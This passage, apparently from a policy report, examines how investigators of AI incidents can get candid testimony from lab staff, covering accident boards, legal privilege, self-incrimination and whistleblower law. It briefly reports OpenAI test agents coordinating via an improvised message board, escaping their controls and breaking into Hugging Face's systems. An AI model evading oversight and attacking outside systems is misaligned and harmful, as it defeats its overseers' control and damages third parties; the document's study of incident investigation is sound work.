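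Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A safety board may spread responsibility across an organisation, but prosecutors can still charge a single employee. Junior staff at an AI company who know this case have good reason to ask for a lawyer before their first interview.

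The party system can also fail. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software for publishing information about the crash without approval. Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

### Boeing's door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an unused exit. Boeing workers had opened it at the factory the previous September so that others could repair rivets, and somebody had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could find no record of the plug being opened. A photograph in a text message between staff showed the closed plug with bolts missing, but not who had left them out.

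Investigators therefore needed to speak to the workers. In March, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee that after two months Boeing still had not named the 25 people on its door team. Boeing replied that it had given some names early on, and it supplied the full list after the hearing. A week later, Homendy wrote that investigators still did not know who had done the work and that the factory's security video no longer existed.

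In the same letter, she worried that public attention to the names would discourage workers from talking, and said the NTSB would use its authority to protect their identities. The board needed the names to find its witnesses, not to publish them. The delay shows why an AI company should keep a list of who worked on each training run or launch. If investigators first have to ask who was involved, staff may reasonably think the company is looking for someone to blame.

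In June, a Boeing executive discussed the missing paperwork with journalists. The NTSB accused the company of breaking the party rules and of presenting the investigation as a search for the individual responsible. It let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information and took away its right to question witnesses at the coming hearing. In August, the NTSB published thousands of pages of evidence, including interviews in which workers described being pressured to keep up with production and having to do unfamiliar jobs. In 2025, the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

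### Lawyers at the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates industrial accidents and cannot issue fines. Its rules entitle a subpoenaed witness to bring a lawyer. They also allow the board to keep witnesses apart. The board can exclude a lawyer who represents several witnesses, or both a witness and her employer, if there is evidence that this would obstruct the investigation.

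A shared lawyer costs the witnesses less and may already understand the case. But the lawyer hears every account and can pass details from one witness to the next, intentionally or not.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already fought over a similar rule, which would have let it exclude shared lawyers whenever its officials had reasonable grounds to believe that they might impede an investigation. A society of reactor operators sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency needed concrete evidence of obstruction before it could deprive a witness under subpoena of their chosen lawyer. Such evidence is hard to get because conversations between lawyers and clients are confidential. Investigators without legal powers, such as METR, can only ask that company lawyers stay away, but they can report it if the company refuses.

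### Lessons for an AI lab

Boards have repeatedly found that the timing of an interview matters more than its formality. Columbia's flight controllers gave unsworn statements on the day of the accident, while Thiokol's staff testified under oath only after hearing other people's versions. An AI company should also secure its records on the first day, as NASA did in 2003.

Investigators should interview people who agreed with the decision under investigation, people who kept quiet, and people who made similar decisions that turned out well. They should also contact important witnesses again some months after publishing their report, since Thiokol's chairman expected things to change once the commission had finished.

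No accident board appears to have tested whether confidential testimony is more accurate, complete or candid than public testimony under similar conditions. Comparing the two shuttle investigations cannot settle the question, because the Columbia board had better records and more time than the Challenger commission, and its witnesses had seen what happened to Boisjoly. Nobody knows what they would have said at a public hearing, and outsiders cannot read their confidential statements to judge how much they added.

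An AI company could test the effect of confidentiality on minor incidents by randomly assigning staff to give accounts either in confidence or for circulation within the company, then comparing both with the logs. This would show whether staff admit more small mistakes in confidence, but probably not whether confidentiality would persuade someone to risk their career or prosecution.

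## Can a statement to investigators be used in court?

A statement to investigators can usually be used in court. An investigator may promise an engineer confidentiality, but a court can order the investigator to hand over the engineer's statement unless the law protects it. Some aviation, military and health investigations have that protection, known as a safety privilege. No US law appears to extend it to statements about AI incidents.

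Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An on-call engineer's reasons for letting the test continue would interest both safety investigators and any lawyers suing OpenAI.

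### Protection in aviation and the military

Congress has long barred the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits over air crashes. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions, so a jury has to reach its own view of the cause.

This rule gives a witness little protection. NTSB regulations distinguish the board's report, which gives the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which lawyers may use in court. A plaintiff's lawyer can also read an interview transcript the board has published, question the witness under oath and ask her to explain every difference. The statute covers only damages suits, so it does not restrain a prosecutor, or a regulator seeking to suspend a pilot's licence.

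US law protects cockpit voice recordings more strictly than interviews. Neither side can obtain a recording until a judge has reviewed it in private and decided that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. An AI company's incident channel may be just as revealing, but it has no such protection.

Courts gave the armed forces a stronger privilege. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a man injured in an Air Force bomber crash was suing a manufacturer and wanted the Air Force's investigation report. A federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold statements witnesses had made in confidence, along with the investigators' opinions and recommendations. It ordered the Air Force to release mechanics' factual findings if they did not reveal the confidential material.

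The Supreme Court extended this protection to freedom of information requests in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). A pilot who was severely injured when he ejected from a fighter sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. The Air Force had run two investigations. One collected evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and the companies could get its records. The other was a safety investigation, in which witnesses did not take an oath and the Air Force promised to use their statements only to prevent accidents. The companies requested those statements too, and the court unanimously allowed the Air Force to withhold them.

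With two investigations, keeping one secret does not deprive injured people of evidence, because they still get a full set from the other. But investigators must question the same people twice, which can alter their memories. The privilege belongs to the government, so an AI company cannot create one by promising it. Even the Columbia board had to negotiate with Congress over its promise of confidentiality.

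### How judges weighed the Shoreham statements

Most countries base their air accident investigations on Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. It states that an investigation exists to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Under the annex, investigators should not release witness statements for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to that investigation and future ones. Countries can depart from the annex if they declare the difference, so a witness's protection depends on where she gives her statement.

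English judges applied this test after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham Airshow in August 2015, killing 11 people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived and spoke to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). Sussex Police, who were investigating possible manslaughter, asked the High Court for Hill's statements, cockpit film, and the results of tests the AAIB had arranged after the crash.

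In September 2016, the court released only the film. The judges thought that releasing Hill's statements would discourage people from speaking candidly to the AAIB. They also thought it would be unfair, because the AAIB can require a witness to answer, while the police must tell a suspect that he may stay silent. The police could commission their own tests but had no substitute for the film. No law had required anyone to install the cameras, so releasing the film would not deter witnesses. Prosecutors showed it at Hill's trial, and the jury acquitted him in 2019.

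If a court applied the same reasoning to an AI incident, it would treat logs and chat messages like the film, and the on-call engineer's interview like Hill's statements. Prosecutors could learn that she saw the alert at 10:14 and closed it at 10:16, but not how she explained this to safety investigators. The judges had no measurements of how much disclosure deters witnesses. They relied on judgement and on investigators' experience, as Gehman had when he warned Congress about the Columbia statements.

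The UK has since written a similar rule for hospitals. The Health and Care Act 2022 set up the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in patient care, and made it a crime to disclose the body's "protected material" without authority. Protected material covers nearly everything the body holds for an investigation and has not published, including staff interviews. The body can disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety, or to help prosecute someone who lied to it. Anyone else has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety. The government proposed giving coroners direct access, but the House of Lords objected, and coroners must also apply to the court.

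This is a better model for an AI investigator than the NTSB's rule, because it protects the interview itself. A nurse or engineer can also read the exceptions before she speaks, though she can't be certain how a judge will apply them.

### Statements to the company's lawyers

An engineer at an AI company will probably speak to her employer before any outsider. If she speaks to its lawyers, attorney–client privilege may keep the conversation out of court. The leading case is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The drug company Upjohn had asked its lawyers to look into payments to foreign officials, and tax investigators demanded the answers that managers had given the lawyers. The Supreme Court ruled that the privilege covered communications from employees at any level, if the company needed the information to get legal advice.

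But the privilege belongs to the company, so lawyers open these interviews with an Upjohn warning. They tell the employee that they represent the company and not her, that the conversation is privileged, and that only the company can decide to waive the privilege and share what she says with others, including the government. A company that wanted to settle with a regulator could hand over the notes of her interview even if she objected.

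When William Ruehle, the finance chief of the chipmaker Broadcom, faced criminal charges over share options, prosecutors wanted to use what he had told a law firm that was also defending him personally in related lawsuits. The lawyers said they had given him the warning, but he did not remember it. In 2009, a federal appeals court let prosecutors use his statements, mainly because he had known that the firm would report its findings to Broadcom's auditors. A signed copy of the warning would at least have settled what the lawyers told him.

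Even if privilege has not been waived, it protects only the conversation with the lawyers. An opposing lawyer cannot ask the on-call engineer what she told the company's lawyers about the alert, but can ask whether she saw it and why she let the test continue. She would have to answer from memory, perhaps two years after the incident.

Companies also try to protect written incident reports by having a law firm commission them. The US bank Capital One tried this after a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and the bank claimed the report as work product, which is material prepared because of expected litigation. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, finding that the bank would have needed much the same report anyway. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind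 of work, had initially paid for the investigation from a business budget, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

AI companies have even more reasons unrelated to lawsuits to write an incident report. They need to repair the test environment, meet reporting deadlines and reassure customers. A lawyer's name on the contract is therefore unlikely to protect a report that quotes engineers and circulates widely within the company.

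Sharing material with an outside evaluator can weaken the privilege further. A company generally loses attorney–client privilege over a conversation if it voluntarily reveals the conversation to an outsider who is not helping its lawyers advise it. METR would struggle to claim that it was both helping the lawyers and independent. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because courts usually ask whether the company has made the material easier for an opponent to obtain. Sharing it with an evaluator who intends to publish may do that.

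Lawyers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep interview notes away from evaluators, and Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team let the company redact privileged material. But a company could also route awkward interviews through its lawyers to hide them from evaluators. If the evaluator questions the engineer directly, the company doesn't have to reveal any privileged notes. However, what the engineer says in that interview isn't privileged, and a court could order the evaluator to produce its record.

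### The right to refuse an answer

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that might help convict them of a crime. An engineer can rely on it when a prosecutor, a congressional committee or an opposing lawyer questions her, but she generally has to say she is relying on it. If someone has sued her personally, a civil jury may hold her silence against her. Companies do not have this right, so her employer cannot use it to withhold her messages.

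The Fifth Amendment limits the government, so a private employer can usually dismiss someone for refusing to answer. Public employees rely on *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967). State officials investigating the fixing of traffic tickets told police officers that they could stay silent but might lose their jobs if they did. The officers answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because officers who had to choose between keeping their jobs and staying silent had not spoken freely.

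Under the Garrity rule, a US public employer can require staff to answer questions about their work, but prosecutors cannot use those answers to convict them, except of lying in the answers themselves. The employer can still use the answers to discipline them. If an AI company tells an engineer to answer or lose her job, she does not get this protection, because the threat did not come from the government.

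An employee might be able to argue that the government compelled her statement if it was really running the company's investigation. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a judge found that US authorities had in effect outsourced an inquiry into interest-rate rigging to Deutsche Bank's lawyers, and so had compelled a trader's interviews. His conviction stood at that stage because the judge found that prosecutors had not used the interviews against him. A regulator who told an AI lab whom to interview and what to ask might create the same problem, but an ordinary subpoena for documents probably would not.

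The likelihood of a criminal case against lab staff is uncertain. According to Common Dreams, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. The main US computer crime law generally requires intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to attack anyone. Even so, a careful lawyer might tell an engineer to say nothing until prosecutors make their plans clear.

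### What protects AI lab staff in December 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama served a subpoena on 20 August because its Attorney General wanted to know whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had broken consumer protection law.

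Other states followed. California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission would probably step up an inquiry into several developers. In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, had also issued a subpoena.

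These are liability investigations, and they can demand extensive information about what staff have said. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to name every employee involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it. It also required OpenAI to name everyone who had ever "raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing, and to hand over the related documents.

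The subpoena defines documents to include notes, messages and recordings, so it would cover the notes of an internal interview with the on-call engineer. If OpenAI claimed privilege over those notes, it would have to list their date, subject, author and recipients. The state could then see who had spoken to the lawyers, even if it never learned what they said. The subpoena contains no promise to keep any names confidential.

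Naming the people who raised concerns could improve the investigation, since companies have an interest in leaving out their objections, as NASA's account of the Challenger launch did. But an engineer who wrote to her boss in confidence may not want a state prosecutor to learn her name later. If staff expect prosecutors to get their names, some may stop putting their doubts in writing.

Congress also conducts its own inquiries. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. A company can decline to answer a senator's letter, but a committee can issue subpoenas, and Congress does not consider itself bound by attorney–client privilege. In December, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats were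 planning to investigate AI companies.

The protection an engineer has therefore depends on whom she tells:

| Who hears her account | What protects it | How it could still come out |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues at an incident review, with no lawyer involved | Nothing specific | Subpoena or lawsuit |
| The company's lawyers | Attorney–client privilege, which the company controls | The company waives it or shares the notes |
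| An outside evaluator | A contract or promise of confidentiality | Court order or subpoena |
| A state attorney general | Her right to refuse incriminating answers, and any state confidentiality rules | The state brings a case |
| A congressional committee | Her right to refuse incriminating answers | The committee publishes it |
| Her own lawyer | Attorney–client privilege, which she controls | She waives it |

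Two related laws add little protection for statements to investigators. California's SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests but doesn't stop the state from using them to enforce the law. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a new bill would renew the federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which makes it safer for companies and agencies to exchange information about threats. That act was written for data such as attack methods and malicious software, not for testimony such as an engineer's reasons for letting a test continue.

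An engineer who may have made a serious mistake should speak to her own lawyer before anyone else. This delays her initial account, which investigators are advised to take quickly, and she may rehearse it with the lawyer. A company could reduce the delay by arranging independent lawyers for staff in advance and paying for them.

### Proposals for a federal investigator

Arnold and Llerena propose replacing some of this patchwork with one expert body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. They would also limit investigations to one agency, so that companies do not face several at once, and give "certain confidential information" legal protection. They list that protection among developers' legitimate interests, which suggests it is meant for trade secrets more than for an engineer's admission. Their summary in Common Dreams does not settle whether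 a plaintiff or prosecutor could use compelled testimony.

Senator Ed Markey introduced the most detailed version in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with at most three members from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. It is unclear whether Hugging Face would qualify, since it is a private company that hosts AI models and data.

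Markey's board would be designed for safety investigations, working separately from regulators and assigning no legal fault or liability. But barring the board from blaming an engineer wouldn't stop others from using her testimony to blame her. The NTSB has the same gap, and Congress would need to close it with a separate rule.

Other bills would deal with reporting or emergency powers:

- **Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act** aims to improve how the government tracks AI incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) gives 21 July as its date of introduction and lists no co-sponsors.
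- **The FRONTIER Act** in the House defines a "critical safety incident". The definition in the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with unauthorised access to a model.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

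The bipartisan proposal for a cyber and AI review board that DiMolfetta reported in November also includes safeguards for the government's own AI agents. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) noted in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wanted his bill passed before the new Congress took over.

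The United States has already tried a weaker kind of board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021 without power to compel testimony. It still produced a highly critical report on a breach at Microsoft, with the company's help, so an investigator can sometimes learn a lot from voluntary cooperation. But DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued that such a body needed insulation from the market and from changes of government. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's members during an investigation into Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

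### Should compelled testimony be privileged?

An engineer who is subpoenaed has to appear, but she may still not be candid. She can say that she doesn't remember the 27 June alert, and an investigator would struggle to prove that she was lying, because people do forget routine alerts. She has less reason to pretend to forget if she knows that nobody can use her answer against her. This protection also deals with the unfairness that troubled the Shoreham judges, because a witness who has to answer would not be providing evidence for a case against herself.

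If a staff member invokes her Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, the government can force her to answer only by granting immunity. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors then may not use her answers, or anything they discover through them, against her. A law that only kept her transcript out of court would not protect her enough to let the government force her to answer.

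Such immunity can cause a later prosecution to fail. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the verdicts aside in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. The judges worried that a witness who had watched North might no longer know which facts she had learned from him, a problem that memory researchers call source monitoring. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. Investigators of an AI incident could reduce this risk by keeping immunised testimony confidential, but then the public could not check it.

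People harmed by an incident have the best reason to object to a privilege, because they might lose the clearest evidence that a company knew of a danger. Executives could gain the most, because they often know the most damaging facts. But a well-drafted privilege would protect statements but not the underlying facts. A victim could still obtain the alert and the messages about it, and question the engineer under oath. The victim would lose only the explanation the engineer gave to the safety investigator, which she might never have given without protection.

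The argument depends on how often that is true, which nobody has measured. The NTSB's record suggests that confidentiality is not essential, since the board publishes many interviews and still finds causes. But its investigators usually have wreckage and recordings too. At an AI company, the reasons for a decision may exist only in somebody's memory, so a loss of candour could harm the investigation more.

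On balance, a limited privilege seems worth trying. Congress could bar prosecutors, plaintiffs and employers from using a witness's statement against her, with exceptions for deliberate lies and urgent danger, and let a separate liability investigation gather its own evidence. The law would also have to bind state courts, which could otherwise demand transcripts that the federal investigator had promised to protect.

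## Can a lab punish or silence staff who talk to investigators?

A lab can often legally fire an employee for what she tells an outside evaluator, even one the lab invited. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the government or to their own employer, and an evaluator such as METR is neither. This gap drew public attention in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

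### The OpenAI dismissals

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, traces the dismissals to a September news article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article said that Astra's design made its reasoning less visible to humans, and OpenAI reportedly set out to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the attack with METR. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers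 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI found their chats with him used disappearing messages. The company dismissed all three on 1 October.

OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR.

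The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders or being the source of the Astra article. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he regarded this communication as his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and calls this a pretext. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

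Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages. In their public letter of 8 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". A researcher and a company could sincerely disagree about which details are sensitive, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

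The letter warned that the dismissals were discouraging other staff from speaking, and that OpenAI might use them to end or narrow METR's work. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations. It kept working with METR in the November pilots, though on terms Mowshowitz found too narrow. The pilots don't show whether employees now say less to METR.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. Their letter called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the law may not protect them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that California protects disclosures to the government or within the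 company, but not to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, but did not judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

The phone checks matter to future witnesses too. California generally bars employers from asking to see an employee's personal messages, but an employer can ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A lab might therefore ask to read an engineer's messages to an evaluator, even if she sent them from her own phone.

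### What whistleblower laws cover

In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but each protects only certain kinds of reports made to certain recipients. The last row of the table describes a bill that has not become law.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Main remedies |
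|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A lawsuit, an urgent court order, legal fees |
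| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a public inquiry, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
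| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others | A breach of the AI Act, among other EU laws | The employer's reporting channel or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal the technology | Federal agencies, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

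SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but its protection for staff is narrow. It covers reports of a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall well short of this definition. The act also protects employees who report a breach of it, such as when the company fails to report an incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk.

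The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, gives an example of a warning that SB 53 might not protect. Constantin reports that, months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. SB 53 would protect the two employees only if they were covered by the act and had reasonable cause to believe that their warning revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act.

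An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents would have to rely on California's general law. It covers her whether or not reporting is part of her job, but only if she reasonably believes that somebody broke a law or regulation. It would not protect her for reporting a decision she considers reckless but legal.

Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for reporting them, so both Californian laws make retaliation easier for employees to prove. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons.

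New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers dropped a whistleblower section from an earlier draft, so New York staff depend on the state's general whistleblower law, although the new act will give them more possible violations to report. Under the general law, employees are usually expected to try to alert their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

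Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for these reports in November 2025. An employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than her report. But the directive works through each EU country's own law, so an engineer employed in San Francisco may not be able to use it to get her job back, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

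The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help American staff most, because it would protect reports of serious danger even when nobody had broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It does not appear to have passed by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. The bill wouldn't protect reports to private evaluators, because its list of recipients doesn't include private organisations either.

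### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Companies can also keep staff quiet through contracts. A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from revealing certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars her from criticising the company, even if what she says is true and already public. The threat of a lawsuit can silence former employees, who no longer fear dismissal.

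Vox reported in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The agreements also required them to keep that promise secret. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and Sam Altman apologised for the clause. The company then released former employees from the promise unless it had also promised not to criticise them.

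Several laws limit a lab's ability to silence staff by contract. SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer can therefore show a confidential document to her own lawyer for that purpose, but the immunity does not cover showing it to METR.

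The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible breach of securities law. Its Rule 21F-17 includes a ban on enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for this purpose. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because witnesses in its internal investigations had to sign a form warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without approval from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced, but the wording alone broke the rule. An AI company that asks staff to keep incident interviews secret should therefore include a written exception for regulators.

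Whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements had broken this rule. OpenAI said its policy protected the right to make lawful disclosures, and the SEC does not appear to have announced a penalty. The rule covers possible securities violations, not safety in general. A safety problem may qualify if the company has misled investors about it, which is easier to argue at a company with publicly traded shares, such as Anthropic.

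### One engineer, three conversations

Suppose an engineer responsible for responding to safety incidents at a Californian lab believes the company broke SB 53 by failing to report that an agent had escaped from a test. How well she is protected depends on whom she tells and whether the company agreed to the conversation.

| What she does | Protection from dismissal | Protection from a claim that she broke confidentiality |
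|---|---|---|
| Reports the escape to the Attorney General | Clear | Clear |
| Answers an invited evaluator's question about it | Doubtful | Fairly good, because the company agreed to the interview |
| Tells the evaluator something outside the agreed scope | Probably none | Probably none, unless a contract allows it |

The law clearly protects her report to the Attorney General. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, so she is protected even if it turns out that the company had no duty to report. Taking documents is riskier, because courts are less predictable about employees who copy large numbers of files. Protection also comes late, since she may spend years suing while her former colleagues' shares gain value. A court could still admit her statement as evidence in other cases.

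The company would struggle to argue that she broke her confidentiality agreement by answering the evaluator's question, because it asked her to answer. But permission to speak doesn't protect her from dismissal. She could argue that her answer was an internal report because the evaluator was working with the company's consent, but both Californian laws refer to managers and colleagues, and METR's staff are neither. She could also argue that the dismissal violated public policy, but she would need to find that policy in an existing law. No court appears to have decided such a case.

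Korbak's legal position depends on which account of his dismissal is correct. If OpenAI dismissed him for how he carried out an assigned role with METR, he falls in the middle row of the table, where protection is doubtful. If he shared information without OpenAI's authorisation, he probably had no statutory protection, whatever his motives.

An employee can easily cross the boundary between those two rows by accident. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so a researcher who mentioned that a colleague had objected to switching off the filters would probably have gone beyond it. Conversations often stray like this, and OpenAI did let METR publish its researchers' remarks about earlier message boards. But an employee can't count on a lab being as tolerant of an embarrassing remark.

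It would be safer for her to report anything outside the scope to a manager or the Attorney General before mentioning it to the evaluator. SB 53 protects that report if it meets the law's conditions. The company could still object to what she told the evaluator, but if she could show that the protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for what she told the evaluator.

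Moving to Europe would not solve her problem. A private evaluator is not an authority, and telling one in confidence does not make the information public, so the directive's exception for public disclosures probably wouldn't apply.

### What a company could promise

A contract could provide much of the protection that the statutes leave out. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, mostly from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An agreement with an evaluator could adopt part of this idea by authorising anything an employee says in good faith to a named member of the evaluation team, even if it falls outside the scope.

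The company could still control what the evaluator publishes by requiring it to keep out-of-scope remarks confidential and by using any redaction right it had negotiated. The engineer could then speak without first working out the limits of a scope she may never have seen in writing.

The company would also promise not to dismiss, demote or sue her for what she said. The promise would need exceptions, for example for deliberate lies or passing secrets to a competitor, but a broad exception for "sensitive information" would bring back the uncertainty the promise was meant to remove. If the company thinks an exception applies, it should give her written reasons and let someone outside her management chain review them before it dismisses her. That would help an innocent employee answer the accusation and help the company show its reasons were genuine.

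Companies also have a legitimate interest in where these conversations take place, because they may have to preserve records for regulators, as OpenAI did. That is a good reason to discourage disappearing messages about an incident. But staff won't speak freely if their managers can read the messages. The evaluator could instead keep the messages on its own system in case a court needs them.

A promise on the company's website may be hard to enforce. It would be stronger in the employment contract, or in the company's agreement with the evaluator if that agreement says employees can enforce it. California lets a person enforce a contract made expressly for her benefit, even if she did not sign it. The contract could also say how much the company owes an employee if it breaks the promise, including for shares she would have received had she stayed.

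The best objection to letting staff speak freely is that an evaluator may work with several competing labs. One careless conversation about a model's design could cost a company far more than the evaluation is worth, and the company might respond by no longer inviting evaluators. Naming the evaluators staff can talk to, and binding those evaluators to confidentiality, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic already accepts some of this risk by encouraging staff to speak to METR's embedded team as they would to colleagues.

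Legislators could require similar protection by adding evaluators that a company has engaged to the list of people its staff can report concerns to. They would first have to decide which evaluators qualify, because METR answers to no public authority and a company could otherwise choose a friendly firm to receive its employees' complaints.

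## What can a promise of anonymity deliver?

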